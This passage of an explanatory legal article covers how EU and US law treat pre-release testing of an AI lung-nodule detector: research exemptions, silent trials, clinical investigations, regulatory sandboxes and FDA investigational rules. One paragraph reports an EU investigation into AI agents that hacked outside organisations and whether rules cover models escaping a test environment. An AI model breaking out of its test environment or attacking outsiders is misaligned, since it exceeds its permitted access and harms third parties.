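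Many developers would call their next step a pilot at a partner hospital, but neither law has a category of that name. If the hospital's technicians only check that a pre-production version can connect to their image archive, this is still testing, and the Blue Guide does not treat a transfer for that purpose as placing on the market. If the hospital enrols patients under the protocol of a clinical investigation, the detector is an investigational device. But if the hospital's radiologists use the detector on their ordinary patients for three months to see whether they like it, the hospital has begun to use the system for its intended purpose, which is putting into service under the AI Act. This is so even if no money changes hands, the developer calls it a pilot, or the developer promises to remove the software afterwards.

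The development-phase exemption does not depend on who does the research or why, so it covers a company's engineers training a detector for sale as well as a university's doctoral students. Companies can also use the scientific-use exemption, but less easily. Meszaros and colleagues treat an organisation's public or private status as a possible indication of whether the exemption applies, but consider the organisation's purpose decisive: it must carry out the activity exclusively for scientific research. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, reached a compatible conclusion about systems that companies use only internally. It found that Article 2(6) exempts those developed and used solely for research, but not all internal use. A drug company could thus build a scan reader to study tumours in its laboratory and remain exempt. If it also used the reader to screen its employees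 for lung cancer, it would have put the system into service for a medical purpose.

Under Article 21(3) of the MDR, member states may not obstruct the showing of a non-compliant device at a trade fair, exhibition or demonstration. A visible sign must state clearly that the device is there only for presentation or demonstration and cannot be made available until it complies. The scanner manufacturer may therefore show the detector working on stored scans before it has a CE mark, but may not leave a trial copy with an interested hospital. Sales staff also need to be careful with contracts, because under the Blue Guide an offer or agreement to transfer a finished product can count as placing it on the market even before delivery.

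### Whether the exclusions are too vague

Meszaros and colleagues accept the aim of the two exemptions but think they are based on an outdated view of research, in which scientists work in a laboratory and companies later sell the results. Many medical AI projects have academic and commercial partners from the start. Some funders require a company to take part before anyone knows whether the research will have a practical use.

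The phrase "sole purpose" causes much of the difficulty. Meszaros and colleagues describe a team that starts building a melanoma detector for hospital patients but decides midway to finish and use it only for research. They cannot say whether the scientific-use exemption applies. The wording suggests that it does not, because the team did not develop the system solely for research, but regulating a system because of an abandoned plan would make little sense. They also ask what happens when a system built purely for research turns out to be commercially valuable. The article does not state whether such a system would lose the exemption retroactively or could never be used outside research.

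The terms of the scientific-use exemption largely answer the second worry. The exemption requires both development and use to be for research alone, so a system put to a new clinical use loses it from then on. Nothing in the text makes the earlier research unlawful or forbids a research system from becoming a compliant product. The melanoma case is harder, and a regulator could reasonably decide it either way.

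The limits of the development-phase exemption are unclear because the Act does not define "real-world conditions". It defines testing in real-world conditions only as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. Meszaros and colleagues think that running a diagnostic system in a hospital may count even if nobody there sees its output, because the developer is still testing it for diagnosis. Checking only the hardware or the data transfer would probably not count. On their reading, the hospital's silent trial on 3,000 patients may already be outside the exemption.

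The paper also describes how a developer might exploit such gaps. It could split a diagnostic platform into three systems, declare real-world testing only for the one that prepares the images, and quietly keep the two diagnostic models "in the lab" while they benefit from the same live data. It could also feed small amounts of live patient data into what it calls a simulation. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the paper contains no evidence that anyone has tried them. They do show that "in the lab" describes software poorly, because software on a laboratory server can read data from a hospital ward elsewhere.

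Meszaros and colleagues also consider testing abroad. In their example, a Belgian company collects data to train a model and hires a company in India to test it on patients there. They argue that such schemes are unlikely to succeed, because the Act applies to systems that affect people in the European Union wherever the provider is. That argument works well for a system in India that reads European patients' scans, but the Act would probably not apply to the test in their own example, where the patients and the doctors who see the output are all in India. European regulators could examine the test later, if the company tried to sell the product in Europe and had to explain how it had tested it.

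Other critics think that the Act covers too much research rather than too little. The position paper *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act's obligations could apply to many more everyday research projects than AI scientists realise, and that the required documentation may hinder science. It also argues that the exceptions are rather poorly suited to how researchers now work. Both complaints can be right, because a cautious academic may be afraid to rely on a vague exemption while a less scrupulous company relies on it too readily.

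A recent case involving much more general AI has raised a similar problem. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the European Union was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. One question was whether the Act covers models that escape a company's test environment. A nodule detector does not pose the same risk, but the investigation may show how far authorities are willing to treat an activity as exempt testing once it has affected outsiders.

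### The case for keeping them

Recital 25 justifies the exclusions by the freedom of science and the need not to undermine research and development. There is also a practical reason for them, which is that most experimental models never become products, and a researcher testing an idea may not know what the finished system would be for. It would be difficult to write instructions for use, or to assess the risks of a specific clinical setting, for a model that may soon be abandoned. If the Act required this for every experiment, hospitals would spend time documenting models that would never be used in patient care.

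The exclusions also remove less protection than they appear to. Archived scans remain subject to the GDPR, and research on patients remains subject to ethics and device law. If the model becomes a product, its provider must then meet the Act's requirements, so the development-phase exemption only delays most of the scrutiny. This argument is weaker for the scientific-use exemption, which can last as long as the system does, but a system that stays in research does not influence anyone's treatment.

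Release is a reasonable place to draw the line, mainly because outsiders can often observe it. An inspector can find out whether a hospital's radiologists use a program or whether a company has supplied it to customers. A developer's earlier intentions are much harder to establish. The criticism is strongest where the exclusions depend on intention or on an undefined setting, as with "sole purpose" and "real-world conditions". These terms need clearer definitions, but neither problem justifies regulating all development.

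Meszaros and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They want better definitions, criteria for deciding when a system has moved from research to real use, and practical guidelines that the authorities revise as AI changes. They also propose transparency requirements for research projects with private partners, so that universities can pass on their results without giving companies a way around the Act. They warn that too strict an approach could discourage legitimate research or move it to countries with looser rules.

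In December 2025, the European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* reported that stakeholders wanted to know how Articles 2(6) and 2(8) apply in practice, especially to pre-clinical research and product development for medicines and medical devices. The Commission promised to prioritise guidance on this question but gave no date for it. In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* repeated the request for clarity.

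Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, points out that no EU instrument defines research in its operative provisions, but that the Commission proposed in November 2025 to add a definition of scientific research to the GDPR. Wyber expects that this definition could become a reference point for other EU laws. It might help a hospital show that its scan-sorting software serves only science, but it would not settle whether a silent trial counts as testing in real-world conditions.

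## Testing on patients before release in the European Union

European law sets stricter requirements as the hospital moves from testing its detector on stored scans to a silent trial and then to a live study, mainly because each step brings the software closer to decisions about a patient's care.

| Design | In the example | MDR | AI Act, Article 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective study on stored data | Training on 40,000 archived scans, testing on others from the archive | Not a clinical investigation | Does not apply |
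| Silent trial | 3,000 new patients, output hidden | Probably not a clinical investigation if care stays the same | Unclear |
| Live study | 500 patients, radiologists see the marks | Clinical investigation | Real-world testing, but device law may be enough |

### What makes a study a clinical investigation

Article 2(45) of the MDR defines a clinical investigation as a systematic investigation that involves at least one human subject and is undertaken to assess a device's safety or performance. Many hospital studies use devices without this aim. In questions and answers from December 2023, MDCG gives the example of a drug trial that uses a monitor to measure patients' blood pressure. The trial is not a clinical investigation of the monitor because it does not assess the monitor. It would become one if the monitor's accuracy were added as an endpoint.

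A device used for a medical purpose in such a trial still normally needs a CE mark or has to qualify as an in-house device. Suppose a cancer researcher wanted to use the hospital's unfinished detector to monitor patients' nodules in a drug trial. MDCG suggests that the only option may be to make the detector's performance a secondary objective and seek approval for a clinical investigation.

### Studies on stored scans

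MDCG does not regard a retrospective study as a clinical investigation if the analysis is separate from the decision to use the device. The patients' involvement ended before the study began, so the study cannot affect their care or expose them to new risks. This reasoning applies even more clearly to the hospital's archive, because the archived patients were never exposed to the detector. National research rules may still apply, and data law does. The results can later form part of the clinical evaluation, so the hospital should plan the study as carefully as if a notified body would read it.

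Radiology researchers often run a version of this study in which radiologists read the same archived scans with and without the software. No patient is at risk, but the radiologists themselves could count as human subjects because the study measures how they perform with the device. MDCG's guidance on usability tests comes closest to covering this case. Under that guidance, the relevant factors are the purpose of the test and how people are exposed to the device, and manufacturers should document why a test with human subjects falls outside the definition of a clinical investigation. For a study that uses archived scans, that explanation should be short and fairly easy to write.

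### Whether a silent trial is a clinical investigation

None of MDCG's 50 questions on clinical investigations is about silent trials, and the term does not appear in the MDR. The hospital's trial on 3,000 patients is systematic and aims to assess performance, but it is unclear whether it "involves" the patients.

There is a good argument that the silent trial does not involve human subjects. MDCG's answer on retrospective studies equates involving human subjects with exposing them to a device, and stresses that analysing existing data does not change their care. Patients in the silent trial are scanned for ordinary medical reasons. The detector analyses each scan afterwards, and nobody treating the patient learns the result. The main difference from a retrospective study is that the analysis happens minutes after the scan instead of years.

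However, MDCG was writing about data that existed before the study. In the silent trial, the hospital writes its protocol before the patients arrive, as in most clinical investigations. An authority could reasonably conclude that a study planned around future patients involves them, even if it poses almost no risk.

The argument for leaving silent trials out also depends on the trial not changing patients' care. A protocol does change their care if it adds a scan, increases the radiation dose to get sharper images or calls patients back for follow-up. A harder problem arises if the researchers notice that the detector has found a probable cancer that the radiologist missed. Keeping quiet would be difficult to justify, but a protocol that tells researchers to alert the radiologist lets the software's output affect treatment. The hospital needs to settle this with the ethics committee before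 the trial starts, and a trial with such alerts is much more likely to count as a clinical investigation.

MDCG leaves room for national provisions even on retrospective studies, and member states can add requirements for clinical investigations that do not serve a conformity assessment. In Germany, the national implementing act (MPDG) supplements the MDR for these investigations, according to *Notification of Other Clinical Investigations according to Art. 82 par. 1 MDR* from BfArM, the federal authority that receives the notifications. The same silent trial could therefore need only an ethics review in one country and a notification to the device authority in another.

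The sponsor has to choose the correct route, and MDCG encourages it to record its reasons and consult the national authority if in doubt. For a silent trial, consulting the authority is worthwhile even if the hospital is fairly confident, because an email takes little effort and the hospital could otherwise discover after 3,000 patients that the study needed approval.

### What silent trials can find

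McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation as other names for a silent trial. They regard the lack of local evidence on AI's performance, fairness and safety as a major gap in knowledge. A detector that worked well on one hospital's archive may do worse on patients at another hospital, or at the same hospital after it buys a new scanner.

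*The silent trial* (2022) describes a model trained to predict from ultrasound images which infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney, had an obstruction. The researchers measured its accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial. The researchers traced the failure to changes in the patients' ages, the side of the obstruction and the image format. After they corrected for these, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

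A live study that began with the original model would have shown clinicians worthless predictions. The result still needs some caution, because the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery, a decision that also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's preferences. They also treated repeated ultrasounds of the same kidney as independent samples. Neither limitation plausibly explains a fall from 0.90 to chance, but both make the later scores less certain. This single case was chosen to show why silent trials are useful, so we cannot infer from it how often models fail this badly.

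*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, covers silent evaluations and studies of monitoring, updating and performance at new sites. It maps the research instead of pooling it into one estimate of effect because the studies' methods and terminology varied too much.

Even a successful silent trial does not test how clinicians respond to the tool. *AI as an intervention* recommends using silent trials to measure an outcome closely related to the one that matters to patients, and treats randomised trials as a separate, more expensive step. The hospital's silent trial could show that the detector marks 40 nodules that radiologists overlooked. Only the live test can begin to show whether radiologists would act on such marks, and whether false marks would lead to unnecessary biopsies.

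### The two routes for a live study

The live test on 500 patients meets every part of the definition. The European Union's MDR has two main routes for a device without a CE mark, depending on why the sponsor wants the data.

Article 62 covers investigations that form part of the clinical evaluation for conformity assessment, which usually means gathering evidence for a CE mark. Article 82 covers the rest, such as an academic study that isn't meant to lead to a product. The hospital intends to license its detector, and the scanner manufacturer will want to use the results, so Article 62 is the natural choice. If the hospital wanted the detector only for its own use, either article might apply, because MDCG accepts both for in-house devices.

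Pilot studies enrol a limited number of people to get an early idea of safety or performance. MDCG expects sponsors to use Article 62 for these studies, rather than the lighter route for academic studies, and recommends Article 62 whenever there is doubt. Pilot data are generally not enough for a CE mark, but the manufacturer should still consider them in the clinical evaluation.

The sponsor sends an Article 62 application to the national device authority. The two central documents are the clinical investigation plan, which sets out the study's objectives, endpoints and methods, and the investigator's brochure, which contains the information about the device and earlier tests of it that the doctors running the study need. For the detector, the brochure would include the archive results and the silent trial. The sponsor also submits the patient information and consent forms, proof of insurance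 and a signed statement that the device meets the MDR's safety and performance requirements apart from the aspects under study. The detector would therefore need adequate cybersecurity in the live study even if it had performed well in the silent trial.

How soon the study can start depends on the device's risk class. For Class I devices and non-invasive devices in Classes IIa and IIb, the sponsor may start once the authority has validated the application as complete, unless national law requires more. For other devices, the sponsor must wait for the authority to authorise the study. The authority has 45 days from validation to decide, and can take 20 more to consult experts. Software does not enter the body, so the detector gets the faster procedure if it falls in Class IIa or IIb, but not if its intended purpose puts it in Class III. No study can start if an ethics committee has issued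 a negative opinion that is valid for the whole country. The MDR leaves the details of ethics review to national law, so the hospital may have to apply to the committee separately.

Article 82 sets only minimum conditions, including ethics review, informed consent, protection for vulnerable people and the same general safety requirements for the device. Member states decide what else a sponsor must file and whether an authority must approve the study. Germany's MPDG limits this route to studies outside a current or future manufacturer's product development, so it is a poor fit for a hospital already talking to a scanner company.

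During an investigation, machine-learning researchers lose their usual freedom to improve a model whenever they find a fault, because MDCG generally treats a change to the device as a substantial modification. The sponsor must notify the authority within a week of updating the relevant documents. It can introduce the change 38 days after notifying the authority, or 45 days if the authority consults experts, provided neither the authority nor an ethics committee has objected. If the model changes too much, the sponsor may need to submit a new application, since the results from earlier and later patients would otherwise describe different devices.

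The hospital could plan for this by dividing the study into an exploratory stage and a confirmatory one. MDCG accepts such designs in some cases but wants sponsors to use them sparingly, because the first stage may show that the second needs a different design. The authority may approve the study on condition that the sponsor reports the results of the first stage before starting the second.

The sponsor must also report serious adverse events during the study. It has 15 days to tell the authority that the study has ended or stopped early, but 24 hours if it stopped for safety reasons.

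### Performance studies under the IVDR

If the hospital had built software to find cancer in digitised tissue slides, the IVDR would apply instead of the MDR. The IVDR's equivalent of a clinical investigation is the performance study, which establishes or confirms how well a test works analytically or clinically. A performance study does not have to involve human subjects, so a study on stored slides can qualify, even though a study on stored CT scans is not a clinical investigation.

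Most of these studies must meet only general requirements. Article 58 of the IVDR also requires an application and stricter protections when researchers take samples by surgically invasive means only for the study, when the study involves other invasive procedures or risks, or when its results may influence decisions about a patient's care (an interventional study).

This distinction makes silent trials much easier to classify. If the slide-reading software examines specimens from routine care and nobody uses its results to treat the patients, the study is not interventional and would normally fall outside Article 58. The MDR would benefit from a similar distinction. A hospital can cite the IVDR to argue that its silent CT trial deserves lighter treatment, but the argument is limited because the legislators wrote both regulations together and put the distinction in only one.

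### Article 60 of the AI Act

The AI Act's exclusion for development does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which has separate rules in Article 60. Before July 2026, these rules covered only high-risk systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes law enforcement and border control. The European Union then amended the Act to extend the rules to high-risk systems under the product laws in Section A of Annex I, including the MDR and the IVDR.

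The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60* overlaps with device law on some points and differs on others.

| | MDR, Article 62 route | AI Act, Article 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Clinical investigation plan | Real-world testing plan |
| Approval | Validation or authorisation, depending on the class | Approval by the market surveillance authority, with silence for 30 days counting as approval unless national law says otherwise |
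| Ethics review | Required | Leaves other law's requirements in place |
| Informed consent | Required, with special rules for emergencies and people unable to consent | Required, with an exception only for law enforcement |
| Duration | Set by the plan | Up to six months, plus six more after notice and an explanation |
| Use of the output | Depends on the study design | People must be able to reverse or disregard it |

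Article 60 also requires the provider to register the test in an EU database. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and either reduce the risk immediately or suspend or end the test. Authorities can carry out unannounced inspections.

### Must a device study now meet both sets of conditions?

In 2025, MDCG concluded that clinical investigations could go ahead under device law. It relied on a subparagraph of Article 60 that leaves other EU and national law on testing such products unaffected. The rest of the article did not cover medical devices at the time, so there was little reason to think that a hospital also had to meet its conditions. The amendment extended the article to medical devices but kept the subparagraph, so it is now less clear whether a hospital must meet those conditions.

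The wording now gives considerable support to applying both laws. Article 60 lets providers test high-risk devices "in accordance with this Article", and only if they meet all its conditions. It applies "without prejudice" to other testing law, which naturally means that the other law continues to apply, not that it replaces Article 60. The article uses the same phrase about ethics review, and nobody would read that as allowing an ethics committee's opinion to replace the other conditions.

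The definition of real-world testing in Article 3(57) supports the same conclusion. Such a test does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service if it meets the conditions of Article 60 or takes place in a regulatory sandbox under Article 57. The MDR excludes investigational devices from its definitions of these two terms, but the AI Act has no equivalent exclusion. An authority could therefore decide that a hospital that ignored Article 60 had put the detector into service during the live test.

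The purpose of the amendment suggests the opposite conclusion. Legislators adopted it to simplify the AI Act, and according to Recital 26, they extended Article 60 to foster innovation by allowing more companies to test their systems. If device studies could already go ahead under the MDR alone, as MDCG thought, it would be odd for a measure that permits more testing to add a second plan, a second approval and a time limit. On this view, companies can use Article 60 or continue to test under the MDR alone.

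An article published by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, argues that the MDR is the more specific law and the AI Act the more general one. Lawyers usually let a specific rule prevail over a general one when the two conflict. But a hospital can normally comply with both laws at once, for example by running its live test for five months under a plan that satisfies each authority. The article also describes the laws as designed to work together without conflict, so the principle has little application here.

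The new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in the products listed in Section B of Annex I, such as vehicles, and explicitly requires the tests to comply with the relevant product law as well. Article 60 is less explicit, but it requires compliance with its own conditions and preserves the other law, which has much the same effect. The difference in wording is therefore not decisive evidence that legislators chose not to require both for medical devices.

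The legislators also gave the European Commission a power to reduce duplication between the AI Act and product law, but only for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. The Commission therefore cannot use it to exempt device studies from Article 60. Either the legislators assumed that device law would govern these studies and so did not see an overlap, or they did not mind the overlap.

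On the wording, the case for applying both sets of conditions is somewhat stronger. However, Article 60 concerns high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify AI in medical devices as high-risk do not apply until 2 August 2028. Before then, it is hard to see how an authority could require a device study to meet conditions for a category that does not yet legally include the device. MDCG also does not count in-house devices as high-risk, so a study of a tool meant only for the hospital's own use might remain outside Article 60 even after that date.

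Complying with both would be inconvenient for the live test but manageable. The patients give consent anyway, the radiologists can ignore any mark, and a busy department could scan 500 people within six months. The hospital could probably follow up the patients' nodules for longer, since it would no longer be running the software on them, only observing them. The market surveillance authority under the AI Act will usually be the one that already supervises medical devices, which should make it easier to combine the paperwork.

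The silent trial could be a much bigger problem. Meszaros and colleagues think it may count as real-world testing. If it does, it could fall outside the MDR's rules on clinical investigations but under Article 60 of the Act, and the hospital might need informed consent from all 3,000 patients for a study that cannot affect their treatment. The hospital could argue that patients whose scans pass through hidden software do not "participate" in a test, as the Act's definition of a subject requires. It would be strange for the silent trial to face stricter requirements than a purely retrospective study of the same scans a month later, and the Commission should settle the point before 2028.

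### Regulatory sandboxes

The AI Act's other route to real-world testing is a regulatory sandbox. The developer agrees a plan with the authorities, who then supervise development and testing for a limited time before release. Under the European Union's July amendment, every member state must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other countries. If the project includes real-world testing, the sandbox plan must include the testing plan in a single document. Data protection authorities take part if the system uses personal data.

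The extension of Article 60 makes it much less likely that device companies will have to use a sandbox, which Taylor Wessing once expected them to need. A sandbox could still suit a hospital that does not know how to classify its silent trial, because it could get an answer from the authorities before enrolling anyone. Developers who follow the sandbox plan and the authorities' guidance in good faith also avoid administrative fines under the Act, but they remain liable for any harm they cause.

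Joining a sandbox does not replace the application for a clinical investigation. The hospital would also have to use a national sandbox. The Commission's AI Office may set up one for the whole Union, but mainly for systems that developers build on their own general-purpose models, and the rules for that group exclude AI related to medical devices.

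## When duties begin in the United States: investigational use and commercial distribution

In the United States, a company may not market a device that needs clearance or approval until the FDA has granted it. The company also generally may not ship an unapproved device for testing on people unless the study comes under the rules for investigational devices. A hospital testing its lung-nodule detector there therefore mainly needs to know which category of study it is running.

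The rules are in Part 812 of Title 21 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Investigational Device Exemptions*). A study under Part 812 still has many duties. Northwestern University (2025) explains that "exemption" means exemption from the laws that keep unapproved products out of interstate commerce. The sponsor is also exempt from premarket notification, premarket approval, registration and most of the rules on manufacturing quality, but the rules on design and development still apply where relevant.

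Part 812 covers all clinical investigations of a device's safety and effectiveness, except those it lists as exempt. A hospital therefore cannot avoid it by keeping the detector on its own servers and never shipping a copy.

### Three categories of study

| | Significant risk | Nonsignificant risk | Exempt diagnostic study |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval before the start | Yes | No | No |
| Review board approval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
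| Duties under Part 812 | Full | Abbreviated | Almost none |
| Ban on promotion in section 812.7 | Applies | Applies | Does not apply, but the ordinary rules on marketing do |

**Significant risk.** A device is in this category if it presents a potential for serious risk to a subject's health, safety or welfare. The regulation lists implants, life-supporting devices, devices of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, and any other device with the same potential. The detector is very important in diagnosing lung cancer, but it qualifies only if the study could also seriously harm a subject.

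Duke University (2024) tells its researchers that the category depends on how the study uses the device, not on the device alone, and that the board must count the harm from any extra procedures. The same detector can therefore belong in either category. If radiologists read every scan as usual and see the marks afterwards, a wrong mark will mostly lead to some unnecessary follow-up. If the detector is used to choose which scans radiologists skip, a cancer could go untreated for a year. Although the software has no physical contact with patients, a protocol that sent every patient with a mark for a lung biopsy would also be risky.

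The sponsor of a significant-risk study applies to the FDA. The application includes a report of all earlier testing, favourable or not, an analysis of the risks, the consent forms, a sample of the agreement that investigators sign and certification that all of them have signed it. The study may begin once the FDA approves it, or 30 days after the agency receives the application if it has not objected. The FDA can refuse if the risks outweigh the expected benefits and knowledge, or if the study is scientifically unsound. While they wait, investigators may find out whether patients are interested in taking part but may not ask for written consent.

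The regulation treats studies of **nonsignificant-risk devices** as if the FDA had already approved them, provided that the sponsor meets a shorter list of requirements. The sponsor must label the device as investigational, obtain the board's approval, ensure that investigators obtain informed consent, monitor the study, keep certain records and make certain reports, and it must not promote the device. It doesn't have to apply to the FDA unless the agency asks it to.

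**Exempt diagnostic studies.** Section 812.2(c)(3) removes a study of a diagnostic device from nearly all of Part 812 if the testing meets four conditions:

- It is noninvasive. Reading a scan is.
- It does not require an invasive sampling procedure that presents significant risk. A protocol that demanded biopsies to check the detector's marks could fail here, whereas biopsies that the patients' own doctors order as ordinary care should not count.
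- It does not by design or intention introduce energy into a subject. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the patient, but the detector does not. The hospital is safe if doctors ordered the scans for treatment, and much less so if the study adds one.
- Nobody uses the device as a diagnostic procedure without confirming the diagnosis by another, medically established product or procedure.

The last condition is the hardest to meet in the live test on 500 patients. The hospital would argue that a radiologist's reading is the established procedure and confirms each mark. That argument is good if radiologists record an unaided reading before they see the marks, but weaker if the marks are on the screen from the start, because the reading is then no longer independent. The biggest difficulty is the scans that the detector leaves unmarked. A radiologist who has come to trust the software may look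 less carefully at them, and if both miss a cancer, there is no finding to confirm. In a study with marks visible from the start, the hospital would do better to treat the detector as a nonsignificant-risk device, which means more paperwork but does not depend on what counts as confirmation.

According to the University of Kentucky, exempt studies must still follow the FDA's separate rules on informed consent and review boards, but they typically qualify for a faster form of board review.

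### Who decides

The sponsor makes the initial risk assessment and presents it to the review board. According to Northeastern University's *Significant vs Nonsignificant Risk Devices* (2024), the lead researcher counts as the sponsor if the study has no outside funding. Under Part 812, however, an institution that starts a study and has its own employees conduct it is the sponsor. The hospital should settle in writing who the sponsor is before anyone signs a protocol.

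The board then determines the study's risk category, at a convened meeting if the study is nonsignificant-risk (Oregon State University, 2016). After that, it decides separately whether to approve the study, ask for changes or reject it, weighing the risks against the benefits. If the board thinks the sponsor has understated the risk, the sponsor must go through the FDA before the study can start. The FDA can also overrule both the sponsor and the board by requiring an application.

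This system relies heavily on a local review board, which may belong to the same hospital that built the detector. Tamiko Eto, a specialist in research oversight, wrote for PRIM&R, a membership organisation for research ethics professionals, that boards used to let AI projects through as software development and that many later wrongly exempted them as secondary uses of existing data. This is one practitioner's account, not a survey, but the mistake is understandable, because an application that describes the work as "analysis of archived images" contains nothing to prompt the board to ask about devices.

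After talking to FDA staff, Eto recommended asking whether the project is a clinical investigation and whether the software meets the definition of a device. If both answers are yes, somebody has to determine the risk. A board's finding of "minimal risk" under the general federal research rules does not replace that step, because a study's review category is separate from its device status, as UMass Lowell's *IRB Guidance* notes.

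### When a study on stored scans is outside the device rules

Part 812 defines a subject as a person who takes part in an investigation, either as a control or because someone uses the device on them or on their specimen. A scan is not obviously a specimen, so it is unclear whether the people in the 40,000 archived scans are subjects.

The general research rules, known as the Common Rule, exclude research that uses only de-identified data. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, warns in *Research Involving Super Intelligence* that the FDA's rules make no such distinction and treat the data like a specimen. (An executive order has federal agencies use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) On this strict view, a researcher who trains a model to detect people likely to develop a disease needs board review even if nobody could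 identify the patients.

Eto and Lifson (2024), in *AI FAQ*, agree about de-identified data but think Part 812 starts to apply later, in the validation phase, once the software has an intended use and counts as a device. They reason that in the discovery phase, researchers are still looking for a pattern and the software has no defined use, so there is no device to put in a risk category. They were answering questions from other specialists and were not speaking for any institution.

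These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the NIH is discussing board review rather than Part 812. Eto and Lifson's dividing line fits the regulation better, since research counts as an investigation only if it tests a device's safety or effectiveness. But the hospital may cross that line earlier than it expects. If its project file already describes software that marks suspected nodules for radiologists, measuring the software's accuracy on stored scans looks like validation.

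Even then, the practical effect is small. Nobody receives a diagnosis from a test on old scans, so the study should meet all four conditions for an exempt diagnostic study. The dispute mostly affects whether a board must review the work and how consent is handled. The hospital might not have to trace 40,000 former patients, because since 2024 the FDA's rules have allowed boards to waive consent for some minimal-risk investigations.

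Studies that analyze data already collected on a legally marketed device in medical care are more clearly outside Part 812. FDA's *Use of Real-World Evidence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Medical Devices* (2025) states that they are generally not subject to it. A researcher could therefore examine last year's records to see how well a cleared detector had worked. If gathering the data would influence treatment decisions, an investigational exemption may be necessary. The guidance does not settle whether Part 812 applies to the hospital's unreleased detector, but it makes sense to consider the influence on patients' care there too.

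### From study to commerce

During a study under Part 812, section 812.7 prohibits the sponsor and investigators from promoting or test-marketing the device, or representing it as safe or effective for the purpose under study. They may charge for it, but only enough to recover the costs of manufacture, research, development and handling. They also may not unduly prolong the study, which could otherwise let them keep supplying an unapproved product.

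The hospital can still recruit for its study, and the FDA's *Preparing Notices of Availability of Investigational Medical Devices* (1999) explains how the ban applies to recruitment. The hospital can tell patients that it is studying software to look for lung nodules, but it cannot tell other radiology departments that the software finds cancers their staff would miss.

The duty to notify the FDA before marketing depends instead on commercial distribution, which eCFR's *§ 807.3 Definitions* defines as any distribution of a device for human use that is "held or offered for sale". The definition excludes transfers within the same corporate group and distribution under an approved investigational exemption. The second exclusion also covers nonsignificant-risk studies, because Part 812 treats them as having an approved exemption.

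An exempt diagnostic study has no approved exemption for investigational use in effect, so the detector stays out of commercial distribution only because nobody is holding it or offering it for sale. If the hospital began taking orders halfway through, it could not rely on the study to keep the detector out of commercial distribution, even though section 812.7 did not apply to the study.

An offer to sell a device may place it in commercial distribution even if no customer has received it. FDA's *Commercial Distribution with Regard to Premarket Notification (Section 510(k))* (1987) concerns devices that existed before the modern law took effect in May 1976. The agency accepted that such a device could have been in commercial distribution before any unit reached a buyer, if the manufacturer had advertised or offered it for a specific purpose and met other conditions. That policy helped manufacturers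 because older devices had an easier path, so it is only indirect evidence of how the FDA would treat an early offer today.

Supplying a device with good motives can also be unlawful. In February 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to ExThera Medical, a maker of blood filters. According to GRIP's *FDA warns medical device maker about clinical trial, premarket violations*, the company had sent filters to a hospital for compassionate use without first getting permission.

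### "Research use only"

Developers often put "for research use only" on software they are not ready to sell. In American device law, the phrase comes from section 809.10(c), which covers the labels of in vitro diagnostic products, meaning tests on specimens such as blood. The section provides one label for products still in laboratory research and another for products being tested before full marketing. Sponsors using the exemption for diagnostic studies must follow the parts of that section that apply to them. The detector reads scans rather than specimens, so the phrase gives it no special status.

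One exemption from registration does cover imaging software. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) grants it to those who make devices solely for research, teaching or analysis and do not introduce them into commercial distribution. Both conditions depend on what the maker does. A research group that shares a nodule detector with other laboratories for experiments can meet them, but it would not if a clinic were paying it to have patients' scans read by the detector.

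The phrase is also the wrong label for a live test under Part 812. Section 812.5 requires a warning on the device or its immediate package that the device is investigational and that federal law limits it to investigational use. Software may have no package, so the start-up screen and the manual are the obvious places for the warning.

### What took two companies over the line

Exer Labs, a Denver company, sold Exer Scan, software that uses computer vision to analyse how people move. Equipment that measures exercise during rehabilitation is generally exempt from premarket notification, and Exer Scan might have stayed exempt if the company had offered it only for measurement. But on its website the company invited customers to "Use Clinical AI to Diagnose and Treat MSK [musculoskeletal] Disorders" and advertised screening for patients with Parkinson's disease.

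In *Exer Labs, Inc*, a warning letter of 10 February 2025, FDA concluded that screening and diagnosis were a new intended use that the exemption did not cover. Exer had no clearance, approval or investigational exemption for that use. The claims on its website put the product outside the exemption, and FDA did not allege in the letter that the software had harmed anyone or worked badly.

An FDA investigator had also found that Exer had no established procedures for design controls, complaints or internal audits. The company had sent the FDA a plan to correct these problems, but the agency considered parts of it inadequate. A developer that makes a diagnostic claim too early may therefore have to account for how it built the product as well as for the missing clearance.

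SeniorLife Technologies had registered its app as exercise-measuring equipment, but its website advertised a five-minute iPad test of eye movements to detect early signs of Alzheimer's disease and promised a "quick pre-diagnosis". FDA's *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025) treats this as diagnosis despite the softer wording. The app's pages in the Apple and Android stores also showed the FDA's logo and falsely described the app as "FDA Approved".

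A warning letter sets out the FDA's allegations and is not a court judgment. Companies can sometimes resolve one by changing the product. *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the FDA withdrew its complaint against WHOOP after the company changed the feature to meet the requirements for wellness devices.

### The routes to market

A company that wants to sell the detector would probably use the 510(k) route. FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved one group of image-analysis software from Class III to Class II, replacing full premarket approval with a 510(k). The company would need to check which device type covers its software and find a suitable predicate, the older device to which the software would be compared. Under Code of Federal Regulations section 807.81, it must submit the 510(k) notification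 at least 90 days before it proposes to begin commercial distribution.

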